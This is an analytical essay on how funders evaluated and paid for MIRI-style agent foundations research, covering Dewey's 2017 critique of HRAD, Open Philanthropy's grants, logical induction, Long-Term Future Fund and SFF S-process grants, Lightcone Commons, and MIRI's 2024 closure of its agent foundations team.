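HRAD aims to find axioms that completely describe some part of reasoning. Dewey had found no case in which anyone used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. The closest existing work was Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI, an ideal agent that uses a similar predictor to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Two very accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this a much weaker benefit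 than MIRI was promising. He reasoned that if mature HRAD were going to help with advanced AI, some of its early results should already help with present AI, especially if advanced AI turned out to be similar to present AI.

He also saw difficulties in getting from axioms to a working machine. Engineers would have to approximate the ideal methods, and the approximations might need too much computing power or lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Even a correct description might not help. For example, somebody might show that a neural network which predicts its next input is approximating Solomonoff's predictor, but learn nothing from this about how the network might fail. Dewey put the chance that HRAD would apply at 25%, with a question mark. Much of that 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite unlike the machine learning of 2017.

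Soares agreed that AIXI had little influence, but thought this was because it combined ideas the field already used, such as penalizing complexity and searching a tree of possible moves. He considered Bayesian statistics a better precedent because it guides practical machine learning.

Another commenter questioned whether a theory has to be complete to be useful, and gave the example of temporal logic. When several processes in a program share the same data, programmers can use this logic to state requirements such as "a process that wants a resource will eventually get it". It covers only one aspect of the program, but makes that aspect easier to get right. This is a better defence than Soares's, because it describes something an engineer could do with an unfinished theory. Dewey found the comparison interesting. Elsewhere in the discussion, he suggested testing whether HRAD could explain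 how programs like the Go player AlphaGo might fail, since AlphaGo has to estimate the result of a search that is too large to complete, which is a form of logical uncertainty. He thought attempts to apply theory to existing systems were most likely to make him more optimistic.

### The lack of advocates, and the exception of decision theory

Dewey would have expected a very promising line of research to win over more AI researchers than HRAD had. He took the unfavourable 2016 reviews as evidence that the work was less likely to be good basic science or to apply to systems like today's. He doubted that MIRI's unusual writing style and position outside universities explained much of HRAD's limited support. The reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, and some had admired the one by Fallenstein and Kumar. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California,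 Berkeley, had also taken up other topics that MIRI had proposed, such as how to specify values and how to build machines that accept correction.

Dewey then gave an example that counts against his own argument. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, though few professional philosophers supported it. He based this view mainly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work, and partly on the absence of good objections. He attributed the lack of support to social dynamics and poor communication. The same factors could explain AI researchers' lack of support for HRAD, but he thought they probably did not, largely because he knew of no comparable experts who had studied HRAD closely and come away impressed.

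The difference between the two cases therefore depends on the approval of a few people. If a few philosophers can outweigh their profession's indifference, a few machine-learning researchers should be able to do the same for HRAD. Their approval still wouldn't show that the work is useful, since decision theory, one of HRAD's topics, can be excellent philosophy without helping anyone build a safer machine.

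One commenter, who had studied machine learning for four years, thought the field's reaction was uninformative because most AI researchers had never come across the problems MIRI worked on. That is fair for the field at large, but not for Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, who had read the papers. Their assessment was probably Dewey's biggest piece of evidence.

Wei Dai, who had worked on decision theory with people at MIRI, objected that all four advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it. Open Philanthropy had also made a grant to the AI company OpenAI, where two of the four worked, apparently without consulting advisers who were similarly inclined to be critical of it. Another commenter replied that Christiano had begun with MIRI's approach and moved away from it, and that it was hard to think of anyone outside MIRI who knew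 its work better. Dai named eight other people, but three of them had joined MIRI by then, which suggests how hard it was to find a judge who knew the theory well and was not already inclined to like it.

### From 20% to 10%

Given these two concerns, Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI around the time when advanced AI first became possible. This estimate assumed that HRAD had reached a high level of maturity and that people had done relatively little other alignment research. He lowered it to about 10% when he assumed a reasonable amount of other research, and he thought this lower figure should guide decisions. Both estimates assume that somebody has developed the theory, so they don't account for how likely MIRI was to develop it.

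The other research Dewey had in mind was mostly "learning to reason from humans", an approach he took largely from Christiano's writing. Developers would train an AI to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. To reach a harmful decision, such a system would have to go through a series of steps that people endorsed. It could also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help. Dewey did not think it needed a perfect model of human judgment, since even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they would not approve of being killed. If a lack of theory turned out to be dangerous, he expected some earlier, weaker systems to fail in ways that would alert researchers to the gap.

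Dewey put 75% on this kind of research being more promising than HRAD, again with a question mark. He did not show how that lowers 20% to 10%. If HRAD mattered only where the alternative failed, and the two were independent, the result would be a quarter of 20%, or 5%. He may have expected theory to be of some use even if the alternative succeeded, and he did say that parts of it, such as logical uncertainty, might be necessary. He also gave weight to MIRI's judgment, and wrote that it would be wrong to give its staff only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than he was. His percentages are too rough for a more precise calculation.

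Dai thought it was too early to prefer Christiano's approach, which had received perhaps a tenth as much public discussion as MIRI's and might look better only because fewer people had attacked it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticise, and that many of their problems would also come up in MIRI's approach. For example, Solomonoff's predictor has reliability problems much like those of machine learning. Dai was right that an idea with few critics can look better than it is. But Dewey had found it much harder to get a detailed argument for HRAD than for Christiano's approach, even though MIRI had been making its case for years. Dewey was also right to plan for something like the machine learning of the time. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that companies train on human writing and feedback, although this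 has not made them reliably safe.

### Why a 10% chance was worth some money

Dewey was "excited to support at least some HRAD work" despite his doubts. Other funders and AI researchers were much more likely to neglect HRAD than other safety research, so Open Philanthropy's money could make a difference if the theory turned out to matter. MIRI could also use more money at once, whereas other technical safety projects usually needed a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time as well. Most importantly, Dewey wanted enough of this work to continue for people to find out if he was wrong. That meant gathering evidence about whether the theory applied to advanced AI, and giving other researchers a chance to come across it and be convinced.

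Dewey was significantly keener on other research than on HRAD because of its value for field-building. He expected most of the benefit of Open Philanthropy's current technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks from advanced AI. HRAD had attracted few AI researchers, so a grant for it would probably add fewer such people than a grant for research that a machine-learning student might already want to do. He thought MIRI was already about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to do more HRAD.

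A commenter who considered 10% too low asked whether Dewey would have said the same of a MIRI half or twice as big. The commenter argued that if a line of work has a 10% chance of being instrumental in preventing a catastrophe, everyone available should work on it. The question about size is a good one, because Dewey gave no calculation for his answer. But the commenter's conclusion doesn't follow. Dewey's 10% assumed a mature theory, so an extra researcher adds the full 10% chance only if the theory would not be completed without them. That researcher might also do more good working on something else.

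### Logical induction

Open Philanthropy made the $3.75 million grant of October 2017 largely because a machine-learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents it as a stock market. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner who thinks a claim is 30% likely sets its price at 30 cents. Each day, a slow process proves more theorems, and the reasoner sets new prices at which it has to buy and sell.

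Traders are computer programs that try to profit from bad prices. Each day, a trader places orders based on the prices so far, and its daily running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. From then on it pays 50 cents for shares worth a dollar, and its profit grows without limit.

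A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Garrabrant and colleagues value shares in unsettled claims by considering every combination of true and false claims that the theorems so far have not ruled out by simple logic. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind can exploit its prices.

Many good habits of reasoning follow from that one condition. If a program can output 0 or 1 but not both, and the reasoner prices each possibility at 60 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and never owe more than $1. If the reasoner charges 30 cents for every claim that some distant digit of pi is a 7, a trader who sells these shares will owe a dollar only about one time in ten, and can control the risk by limiting how many bets are unsettled at once. The reasoner can stop such traders only by correcting its prices, so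 if the digits are hard to predict, the price has to approach 10 cents. Logical induction thus combines logical relations with statistical patterns, which MIRI's earlier methods could not do.

The reasoner still has to find prices that nobody can exploit, which is hard when a claim refers to its own price. Take the claim "my price is below 50 cents". At any lower price the claim is true and worth buying, and at 50 cents or more it is false and worth selling. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling would leave no stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change, so that there is a price at which the trader neither buys nor sells. Their algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one and looks for prices at which this combined trader has nothing to gain.

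"Logical Induction" proves that its algorithm works, and also that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. The second result has some bearing on the old problem of how an agent can trust a smarter successor. But the paper calls its own account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power, does not choose which questions to work on, and may take an extremely long time to show its good properties. An expert could reasonably admire the work without expecting anyone to use it.

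### The weight of one review

The reviewer was interested in AI safety and very highly regarded in machine learning, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered the reviewer outstanding. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer or quote the review in its record of the grant. It had previously found nobody with similar credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research. Its advisers' opinions, taken together, still left it sceptical, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

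Open Philanthropy already knew about logical induction when it gave MIRI only $500,000, because MIRI had presented the result to Christiano and Dewey during the 2016 review. By 2017 MIRI had written it up in full, and someone whose judgment Open Philanthropy trusted had admired it. This was close to the kind of expert support that Dewey had found for MIRI's decision theory but not for HRAD.

Only part of the $3.75 million grant resulted from the review. Dewey had written in Open Philanthropy's December 2016 suggestions for individual donors that MIRI would probably get the same amount again the next year. Compared with that, the new grant added $750,000 a year, or $2.25 million over three years. Open Philanthropy also had a reason for the increase unrelated to MIRI's work. It had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized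 endorsement.

The choice of investigator also mattered. Despite Dewey's essay, the grant's investigator was Nick Beckstead, who was already inclined to give more before the review gave him a new reason to. He had written in the same December 2016 suggestions that he tended to favour larger grants to organisations like MIRI than his colleagues did. Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman, whom he trusted and who both had some connection to MIRI, had told him that the 2016 grant should have been bigger. Beckstead added that his views on AI risk had moved towards Yudkowsky's and might well move further.

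A single enthusiastic review is also weaker evidence if the funder has asked many people. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of outstanding researchers would be excited by logical induction even if it were a dead end. A funder who consulted one of them would have a 5% chance of hearing such praise, and a funder who consulted ten would have about a 40% chance of hearing it at least once. Open Philanthropy had been looking for such a person, since it says it had failed to find one before.

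The review was good evidence that MIRI could produce first-rate theory, which Open Philanthropy had reason to doubt after the 2016 reviews. It was much weaker evidence about Dewey's main concern, because someone can be an excellent judge of a theorem without knowing whether future AI systems will reason the way it describes. For a funder willing to back long shots, one excellent judge's strong belief in a project may be enough to justify funding it. Other donors could read nine of the 2016 reviews and disagree with them, but they had to take this one on trust.

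Open Philanthropy still left part of the decision to other donors. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the increase depended on MIRI's ability to raise an equal amount elsewhere. Open Philanthropy generally avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding, so that the organisation would not depend on it too heavily. MIRI easily met the condition. Its year-end fundraiser brought in about $2.5 million from 358 donors, including matching funds it expected to receive (MIRI, 2017).

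### A committee takes over

Some observers worried that one person had so much influence. A guide for donors, *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, describes Beckstead as probably the most important funder of AI safety work at the time, since he also managed the Long-Term Future Fund. It adds that the field's health should not depend on one person, however good.

By 2019 Open Philanthropy had handed decisions about the size of MIRI's grants to a small committee of its own staff and trusted outside advisers. As Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains, the members read material from several organisations, discussed them, and each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget, part of which they could vote to save. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals, hoping to make its judgments less idiosyncratic. It chose an average over a majority vote so that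 individual opinions would still count. One enthusiastic member could no longer decide a grant alone but could still double it. If four members proposed $1 million for an organisation and a fifth proposed $6 million, the organisation would get $2 million.

| Year | Grant to MIRI | Period | Investigator | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Beckstead, with Dewey's help | A long explanation and nine reviews |
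| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Beckstead | A few paragraphs, mainly on logical induction |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | The committee | A reference to earlier explanations |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | The committee | A reference to earlier explanations |

The 2019 grant was in addition to the 2017 one, and the figure includes money that Open Philanthropy added in November. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI planned to spend it on alignment research, a summer fellowship, workshops for computer scientists and internships, among other things. For the 2020 grant, Open Philanthropy again wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. Together with what remained of the 2019 money, the 2020 grant gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of its expected budget, according to MIRI (2020). About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant was to come from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur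 who had become Open Philanthropy's partner. Without his share, the grants would have covered almost exactly half of the budget. Open Philanthropy later ended the partnership, and other funders supplied the money.

Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 to help programmers and other technical people move into AI safety, with stipends for three to six months. That brought its total grants to MIRI since 2016 to about $14.8 million. The four grants in the table were all for general support, so they do not show how much Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for theory alone.

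The public records also do not explain why the committee settled on $7.7 million when its view of the pros and cons had hardly changed. Open Philanthropy admitted that it was not giving these organisations the oversight and vetting it ideally would, and that individual donors sometimes believed its investigations were more thorough than they were. A donor who took the 2020 grant as a new expert verdict on MIRI's research would have made that mistake. Open Philanthropy discontinued the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to two grantmaking teams within the organisation.

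## Small grants to individual theorists and the S-process

A theorist who works alone may have only a few forum posts and a request for a year's salary, whereas MIRI had staff, reserves and a funder whose programme officer spent 100 hours on its ideas. The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) have both backed many such theorists. The Long-Term Future Fund had a small committee that scored applications and published its reasons. SFF uses the S-process, in which several recommenders state how valuable each additional dollar to an applicant would be, and software calculates the grants from their answers.

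### What the Long-Term Future Fund relied on

In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Alex Turner $30,000 to work towards a "Limited Agent Foundations" thesis. Turner studied ways to stop an AI from causing side effects, such as a cleaning robot breaking a vase in its way. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, liked that Turner had reviewed mathematics textbooks in public, written up his ideas early and asked for criticism. Habryka doubted that this line of research would lead to much progress on the central alignment problems, but he supported the grant because he thought Turner might later find something better to work on. He asked readers not to take the grant as an endorsement of the research.

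The managers were keener on John Wentworth's research. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on 27 grants, four of the six managers gave his application for $35,000 the highest possible score, one scored it lower, and one did not score it. Wentworth wanted to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that most details of a physical system stop mattering at a distance, so a short summary is enough. For example, someone who wants to know whether a balloon will burst needs the pressure of the gas inside, but not the position of each molecule. If different minds tend to arrive at the same summaries, an AI may have many of the same concepts as people, which would make it easier to give it human goals.

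The managers justified this grant mainly by Wentworth's record. They wrote that he had produced a huge amount of high-quality work and had influenced top AI safety researchers. Influence on other researchers is a form of standing, so to some extent the fund was awarding money based on standing. The managers could also judge some of the work themselves, since one of that round's guest managers, Evan Hubinger, was a researcher at MIRI.

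Adam Shimi received $60,000 for a year of research after a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing. He planned to formalise goal-directedness, or what it means for a system to pursue a goal. The manager Adam Gleave had read Shimi's literature review on the subject and thought it an excellent introduction. Gleave also gave weight to Shimi's research training and to his plan to find a job at an organisation, which the pandemic had made harder. Another factor was about an hour a week of mentorship from Hubinger, who did not vote on the grant.

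Gleave's main worry was that Shimi's earlier papers had only six citations. He did not know distributed computing well enough to judge them, so he relied mostly on Shimi's recent writing about AI. He doubted that anyone would find a definition of goal-directedness that everybody accepted, but thought that trying to find one would expose hidden assumptions. This case for theory is modest and believable because the work can help other researchers even if it fails at its stated aim.

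Joe Collman, whom the fund had supported in 2019 and 2020, asked for $35,000 to continue his work. Part of it was on debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges who is right. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka et al., 2021) reports that Collman had found a new problem with debate and had an idea for improving the method. He had not written the idea up in detail, so Gleave could not assess it fully. After an interview, Gleave gave him the benefit of the doubt because high-risk research may take a long time to produce anything, but said he would put more weight on concrete output if Collman applied again.

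In all four cases the managers mostly asked whether the applicant was a good researcher, and they accepted whatever evidence was available. That is reasonable for grants of this size, because thorough investigations would leave a fund much less money for research. Gleave wrote in the May report that he would be very excited to buy an extra hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time for $50, and would still weakly favour it at $100. At $100 an hour, a 100-hour investigation like the one into MIRI would cost $10,000, more than a quarter of Wentworth's grant.

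The fund's published reasons for its grants were unusually frank, although grantees saw them before publication and, from July 2021, could choose not to have a public report. The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* (2021) explains that the managers were writing less about each grant because they had more grants to make and little time, and that they expected to write one sentence about most future grants. It also lists $50,000 for Wentworth, which the managers recommended to a private donor instead of paying from the fund. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund and worked at Open Philanthropy, warned that neither a grant nor the lack of one was a sign of what Open Philanthropy would do.

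In 2022 the fund gave $25,000 for an evaluation of alignment theory agendas. Paying one person to study the agendas properly could save many donors from doing it themselves, if they can read the result.

The fund had much less money by 2026, the year it closed. In 2021 it had expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million, at least twice what it gave in 2026. Its managers had always had some ties to the S-process. In 2021 they received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn through SFF, and Habryka's team helped build the software that SFF uses.

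### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

For each round, SFF recruits a group of recommenders, who read the applications and declare any conflicts of interest. Each recommender then draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good one more dollar would do after the applicant has received a given sum. The curve cannot rise as the sum grows. The software highlights the applicants on whom recommenders disagree most, to help them decide what to discuss when they meet. They can change their curves after hearing each other's arguments.

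Tallinn, as the funder, draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct more of his money. The software then takes the recommenders in turn, each time giving a small sum ($1,000 in 2021) to whichever applicant that recommender values most at the margin. As an applicant receives more money, the value of the next dollar falls, and the recommender's money starts going to another applicant. This continues until the money runs out.

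An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from a committee vote. Two recommenders, Ann and Ben, have $100,000 to give away. A theory group could use $50,000, and a lab that tests AI models could use $100,000. Ann thinks the theory is the best option, while Ben thinks it is worthless.

| Where the money would go | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory group, $50,000 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
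| Testing lab, first $50,000 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Testing lab, next $50,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

A committee that averages the scores and funds everything above 0.6 gives the whole $100,000 to the lab, because the theory group averages only 0.5. In the S-process, Ann and Ben would each direct $50,000. Ann's money would go to the theory group, which she values at 1.0, and Ben's to the lab, which he values at 0.9. Only the order of each person's own values matters here, so Ann's money would go to the same place if she doubled all her numbers.

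Open Philanthropy's former committee averaged the sums its members proposed, so its result would have fallen between the two. Ann would have proposed an even split and Ben $100,000 for the lab, so the theory group would have received $25,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* (2022) describes a process meant to fund what at least one recommender is excited about, even if others are not. That is not always the best use of the money. In the example, the committee spent its second $50,000 on something with an average value of 0.65, while the S-process chose something with an average of 0.5. A funder who trusted Ann and Ben equally should have preferred the committee's choice.

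The S-process does better if Ann's high score is more informative than Ben's zero. This may well be true of theory, since Ann may have spent months with the work while Ben couldn't follow it. Suppose the theory is worth 1.0 if Ann is right and nothing if Ben is. Then giving it $50,000 is better than giving the lab a second $50,000 only if Ann has more than a 65% chance of being right. That is a lot of confidence to place in one person when another has looked at the same application and seen no value in it.

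### What theorists received in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2025 round had twelve recommenders: six in the Main Track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) also describes a thirteenth, simulated recommender. The software gave it the average of the other recommenders' curves, with each person weighted equally, and a share of the money to direct. SFF therefore ran something like Ann and Ben's committee alongside the ordinary S-process.

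The table shows what six applicants in or close to agent foundations received. AFFINE is the Agent Foundations Field Network, which made two applications, and CORAL is the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, Vanessa Kosoy's group. The Fairness Track recommended nothing for any of the six applicants.

| Applicant | Main Track | Freedom Track | Simulated average | Total | Already awarded as a speculation grant |
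|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 | $20,000 |
| John Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 | $200,000 |
| AFFINE | $43,000 | $161,000 | $40,000 | $244,000 | $20,000 |
| David Lorell | $80,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $230,000 | $130,000 |
| James Payor | $105,000 | $34,000 | $63,000 | $202,000 | $210,000 |
| CORAL | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 | $50,000 |

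Together the six received about $1.67 million, or roughly 5% of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended in the round. Wentworth's share was more than seven times his 2021 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund.

The simulated average gave these theorists about 10% of its money, compared with 5% for the Freedom Track and 4% for the Main Track. If they had depended on a few enthusiastic recommenders, its share should have been the lowest of the three. One reason it was higher may be that the simulated average had only $3.58 million to direct, so it could fund only whatever was near the top of its list. An average can also be high because two or three people gave very high values. Still, by 2025 the better-known theorists seem to have had support from several recommenders, and they might have done well with an ordinary committee too.

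One of AFFINE's two applications, for algorithm design, was closer to the case of Ann and Ben. The Main and Fairness Tracks gave it nothing, the Freedom Track recommended $64,000, and the simulated average added $15,000. A track's members may give nothing to work they value, either because they run out of money before they reach it or because they know others will pay for it.

The S-process makes it easier for contested theory to get money, but it doesn't show which contested theory is good. One recommender could fall for an impressive but empty theory and fund it, even though the other eleven see through it. That recommender would then have less to spend on other favourites, and Tallinn can direct less money through people whose earlier choices turned out badly. He might find out within a few years that a training programme or a testing lab was a bad choice. With theory, he may not know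 for decades, so a recommender with poor judgment about theory could keep his trust for a long time.

### Speculation grants and applicants without an institution

A full round takes months, and an individual may not be able to wait that long for a salary. SFF therefore gives some people budgets to award speculation grants before the recommenders have finished. If the recommenders later favour the same applicant, the speculation grant counts towards the total. If they recommend less than the applicant has already received, the applicant keeps the difference. Payor had been awarded $8,000 more than the recommenders chose for him. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had been awarded $235,000, while the recommenders chose $85,000.

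Speculation grants matter more to individuals than to most organisations. In the 2025 round, they had already covered 77% of the combined amount recommended for Wentworth, Lorell and Payor, compared with about 21% for the round as a whole. The people with speculation budgets had therefore decided most of the round's funding for these three before the recommenders finished.

The S-process suits organisations better than individuals in several other ways, one of which is the shape of the curves. In 2021 recommenders described each curve by the value of the first dollar, the sum beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape in between, which was a straight line by default. With a straight line, if the money runs out when the next dollar is worth half as much as the first, an applicant who could use up to $100,000 gets $50,000, and one who could use up to $200,000 gets $100,000. An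 organisation can usually find a use for twice its budget, but a theorist needs one salary, and half of that may not be enough for them to leave a job.

Because the curves cannot rise, a recommender also cannot show that a grant smaller than a full salary is useless. The recommender can work around this by drawing a curve that stays flat up to $100,000 and then drops to zero, but only if they notice the problem and have time to deal with it.

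Individuals also need a charity to receive the money for them. In 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that Habryka runs, received the grants for Wentworth and Lorell, and the Good Forever Foundation received Payor's. Established theorists can evidently arrange this, but it is an extra step for a newcomer.

A newcomer's biggest difficulty is probably getting into the round. Habryka (2026) announced the Lightcone Commons platform in a post titled *Lightcone Commons*, where he promised to drop SFF's requirement that applicants first receive a speculation grant. A commenter who helps run SFF's rounds replied that recommenders can add an application without one if it arrived on time and they evaluate it themselves. Habryka welcomed this and softened his wording, but said he still wouldn't feel comfortable telling anyone that speculation grants were optional "in any meaningful way".

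SFF's figures support Habryka on this point. According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2026), more than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant, and recommenders rarely add an application without one. So the commenter was right about the rules, but in practice a theorist has little chance without the support of someone with a speculation budget, even though the process is designed to let one enthusiast fund unpopular work.

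Applications that pass the first selection may still get little attention. SFF asks recommenders for about 30 hours of work, and in 2026 they had more than 200 applications left after that selection, which allows about nine minutes for each. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who has taken part in the process four times, writes that he spent longer than this and already knew many of the applicants, but still felt "starved for time". He thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications, though his overall view of it was still positive. Nine minutes is too short to assess unfamiliar mathematics, so recommenders will probably rely on reputation, which favors Wentworth over unknown theorists.

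### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, which Habryka's team launched in the summer of 2026, uses the same basic method for many funders at once. Its recommenders, called evaluators, each rank projects by priority, and each funder can rank projects, evaluators or both. A funder might let one evaluator direct their money until that evaluator's next suggestion is no better than another's, and then divide the money between the two.

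Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one has $2 million to give and another has $1 million, and both want a theorist to get $90,000, they pay $60,000 and $30,000. Without this rule, funders might hold back from a project they like in the hope that someone else will pay for it, and the project would get nothing if they all did so. The rule weakens that incentive. Mowshowitz admits that people could still game the system to some extent, but he thinks it would be obvious if they did.

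The platform also removes some obstacles for individuals. They can apply without a charity, and the platform will find them one if their work qualifies as charitable. Habryka plans a round every three months, and late applications go into the next one. People with discretionary budgets can fund a project immediately. If one of them gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into the person's budget. Habryka hopes that most successful applicants will eventually get at least part of their money within one or two weeks. Max Harms, who runs the Corrigibility Research Fund, plans to use the platform for very small grants to corrigibility projects, as he explains in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026).

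Evaluators on Lightcone Commons do not have to look at every application, and Mowshowitz intends to ignore those outside his main interests. This should help theorists, because an evaluator with 30 hours who knows agent foundations can spend three hours on each of ten theory applications instead of nine minutes on each of 200. But the only people who judge a theory may be those who already like that kind of theory. Nobody has a veto, so a sceptic can stop a grant only by persuading the people who want to make it.

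Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform takes another 3%. An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000, whether it goes to one large organisation or to 20 theorists at $50,000 each, but the 20 small grants would take much more work. Evaluators also earn more when more funders trust them. Funders can read evaluators' explanations and watch their debates, but cannot yet check their choices of theory against any results. Habryka suggests that funders who don't already trust an evaluator spend about ten hours on this material, which may be long enough to judge how the evaluator argues but not whether the theories are good.

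Habryka expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and the Long-Term Future Fund planned to contribute about $2 million. By November the forecast had risen to $45 million. Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants and published a report on the round, and it expects to answer the next applicants in January 2027.

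## MIRI closes its agent foundations team in 2024, and who took over its role

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. The team included Scott Garrabrant, the first author of "Logical Induction". MIRI would no longer fund work on the agenda it had published in 2014, so the researchers had to start looking for funding elsewhere.

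### Why MIRI stopped

MIRI had been losing confidence in alignment research for years. Between 2017 and 2020, while Open Philanthropy was giving it large grants, it focused mainly on a newer, more engineering-heavy programme. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this programme had largely failed. MIRI (2024) said in an end-of-year update that it began cutting back its alignment research at about the same time. It turned towards public communication and governance in 2023, after concluding that alignment research everywhere had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now wanted governments to halt work on smarter-than-human AI.

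MIRI's leaders explained this change of strategy in early 2024. They had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI's leaders expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AI roughly matches people in all areas.

Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the agent foundations team and sponsored it within MIRI. According to the newsletter, they had become steadily more doubtful that such work would produce significant results soon enough, though MIRI still praised the team's "stellar work".

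Lack of money doesn't explain the decision. MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve and to spend between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025. It did not publish what the team cost. If four theorists had cost $200,000 each, keeping them would have added $800,000 a year, and the reserve would still have lasted about two years, the minimum MIRI aims for. But earlier in the year, before its investments did well and it spent less than expected, MIRI had expected a smaller reserve. It also didn't know how many of its old donors would support the new strategy.

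MIRI's leaders also considered a cheaper arrangement, in which the team would become an independent group and MIRI would handle donations earmarked for it. They decided against this, explaining only that parting ways "made the most sense". One reader of the newsletter asked for a proper postmortem of the programme, which would be far more useful to other funders than a few sentences about timing.

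Some people who valued the research thought the split might help it. One commenter had drafted an open letter against the closure but changed their mind after talking to the team. The commenter decided the theorists would be better off raising their own money and choosing their own direction than working for an organisation with little hope for their research. Another thought funders who disliked MIRI's politics might now be more willing to pay for the theory.

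### What a pause would be for

A different commenter thought the closure seemed inconsistent with MIRI's new aim. In their view, a pause in AI development is useful only if people use the extra time, and the obvious use is research on how to build safe AI. If the problem with agent foundations was that it would take too long, a successful pause would solve it.

Someone from MIRI replied that the organization was open to promising projects of every kind, including alignment research that would pay off only if there was a pause. The respondent thought it was good that agent foundations work existed, but said MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in it to keep supporting it. This goes further than the newsletter did, because it suggests that the leaders doubted the research would be worthwhile even with plenty of time.

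This is easier to understand given that Soares and Yudkowsky both thought people should not try to align smarter-than-human AI at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance itself first, for example by running human minds on computers, and to leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. The commenter had anticipated this answer and argued that those people would want as much earlier work as possible.

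If they were clever enough to redo ten years of theory in a few months, the earlier work would save them little time. The commenter's argument is stronger if a pause is short or fragile, because theorists take years to train and a team that has dispersed cannot start work on the day a pause begins.

MIRI agrees that a pause requires research. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on LessWrong, MIRI's former communications manager wrote in 2026 that MIRI had never stopped doing technical alignment research, though it was now a much smaller part of its work. Duleba explained that MIRI does not want to halt AI forever and will eventually need a technical solution. MIRI's position is therefore consistent, but it rests on a low opinion of this particular theory, and MIRI has explained that opinion only briefly.

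### Where the researchers went

Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no new funding. MIRI's long deliberations had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for grants and looking for work had since taken up more.

People inside and outside MIRI advised Demski to continue roughly the same research. He works on what he calls tiling agents. He wants to know when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve properties that matter for safety, and more generally when one intelligence can trust another that it cannot predict in detail. This problem of trusting a successor was part of the 2014 agenda. Demski also hopes the work will show when people can justifiably trust an AI.

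He opened an account on Patreon, a website where supporters pay a monthly sum. He did not expect to live on it, but he liked the idea of receiving money from people who thought his work was important instead of regularly justifying it in applications. The highest tier was at first $50 a month, so he would have needed 167 supporters at that tier to earn $100,000 a year. Commenters urged him to add higher tiers, and someone promptly signed up at $500 a month. Even at that tier he would have needed 17 supporters, a number only a theorist with many admirers could hope to find.

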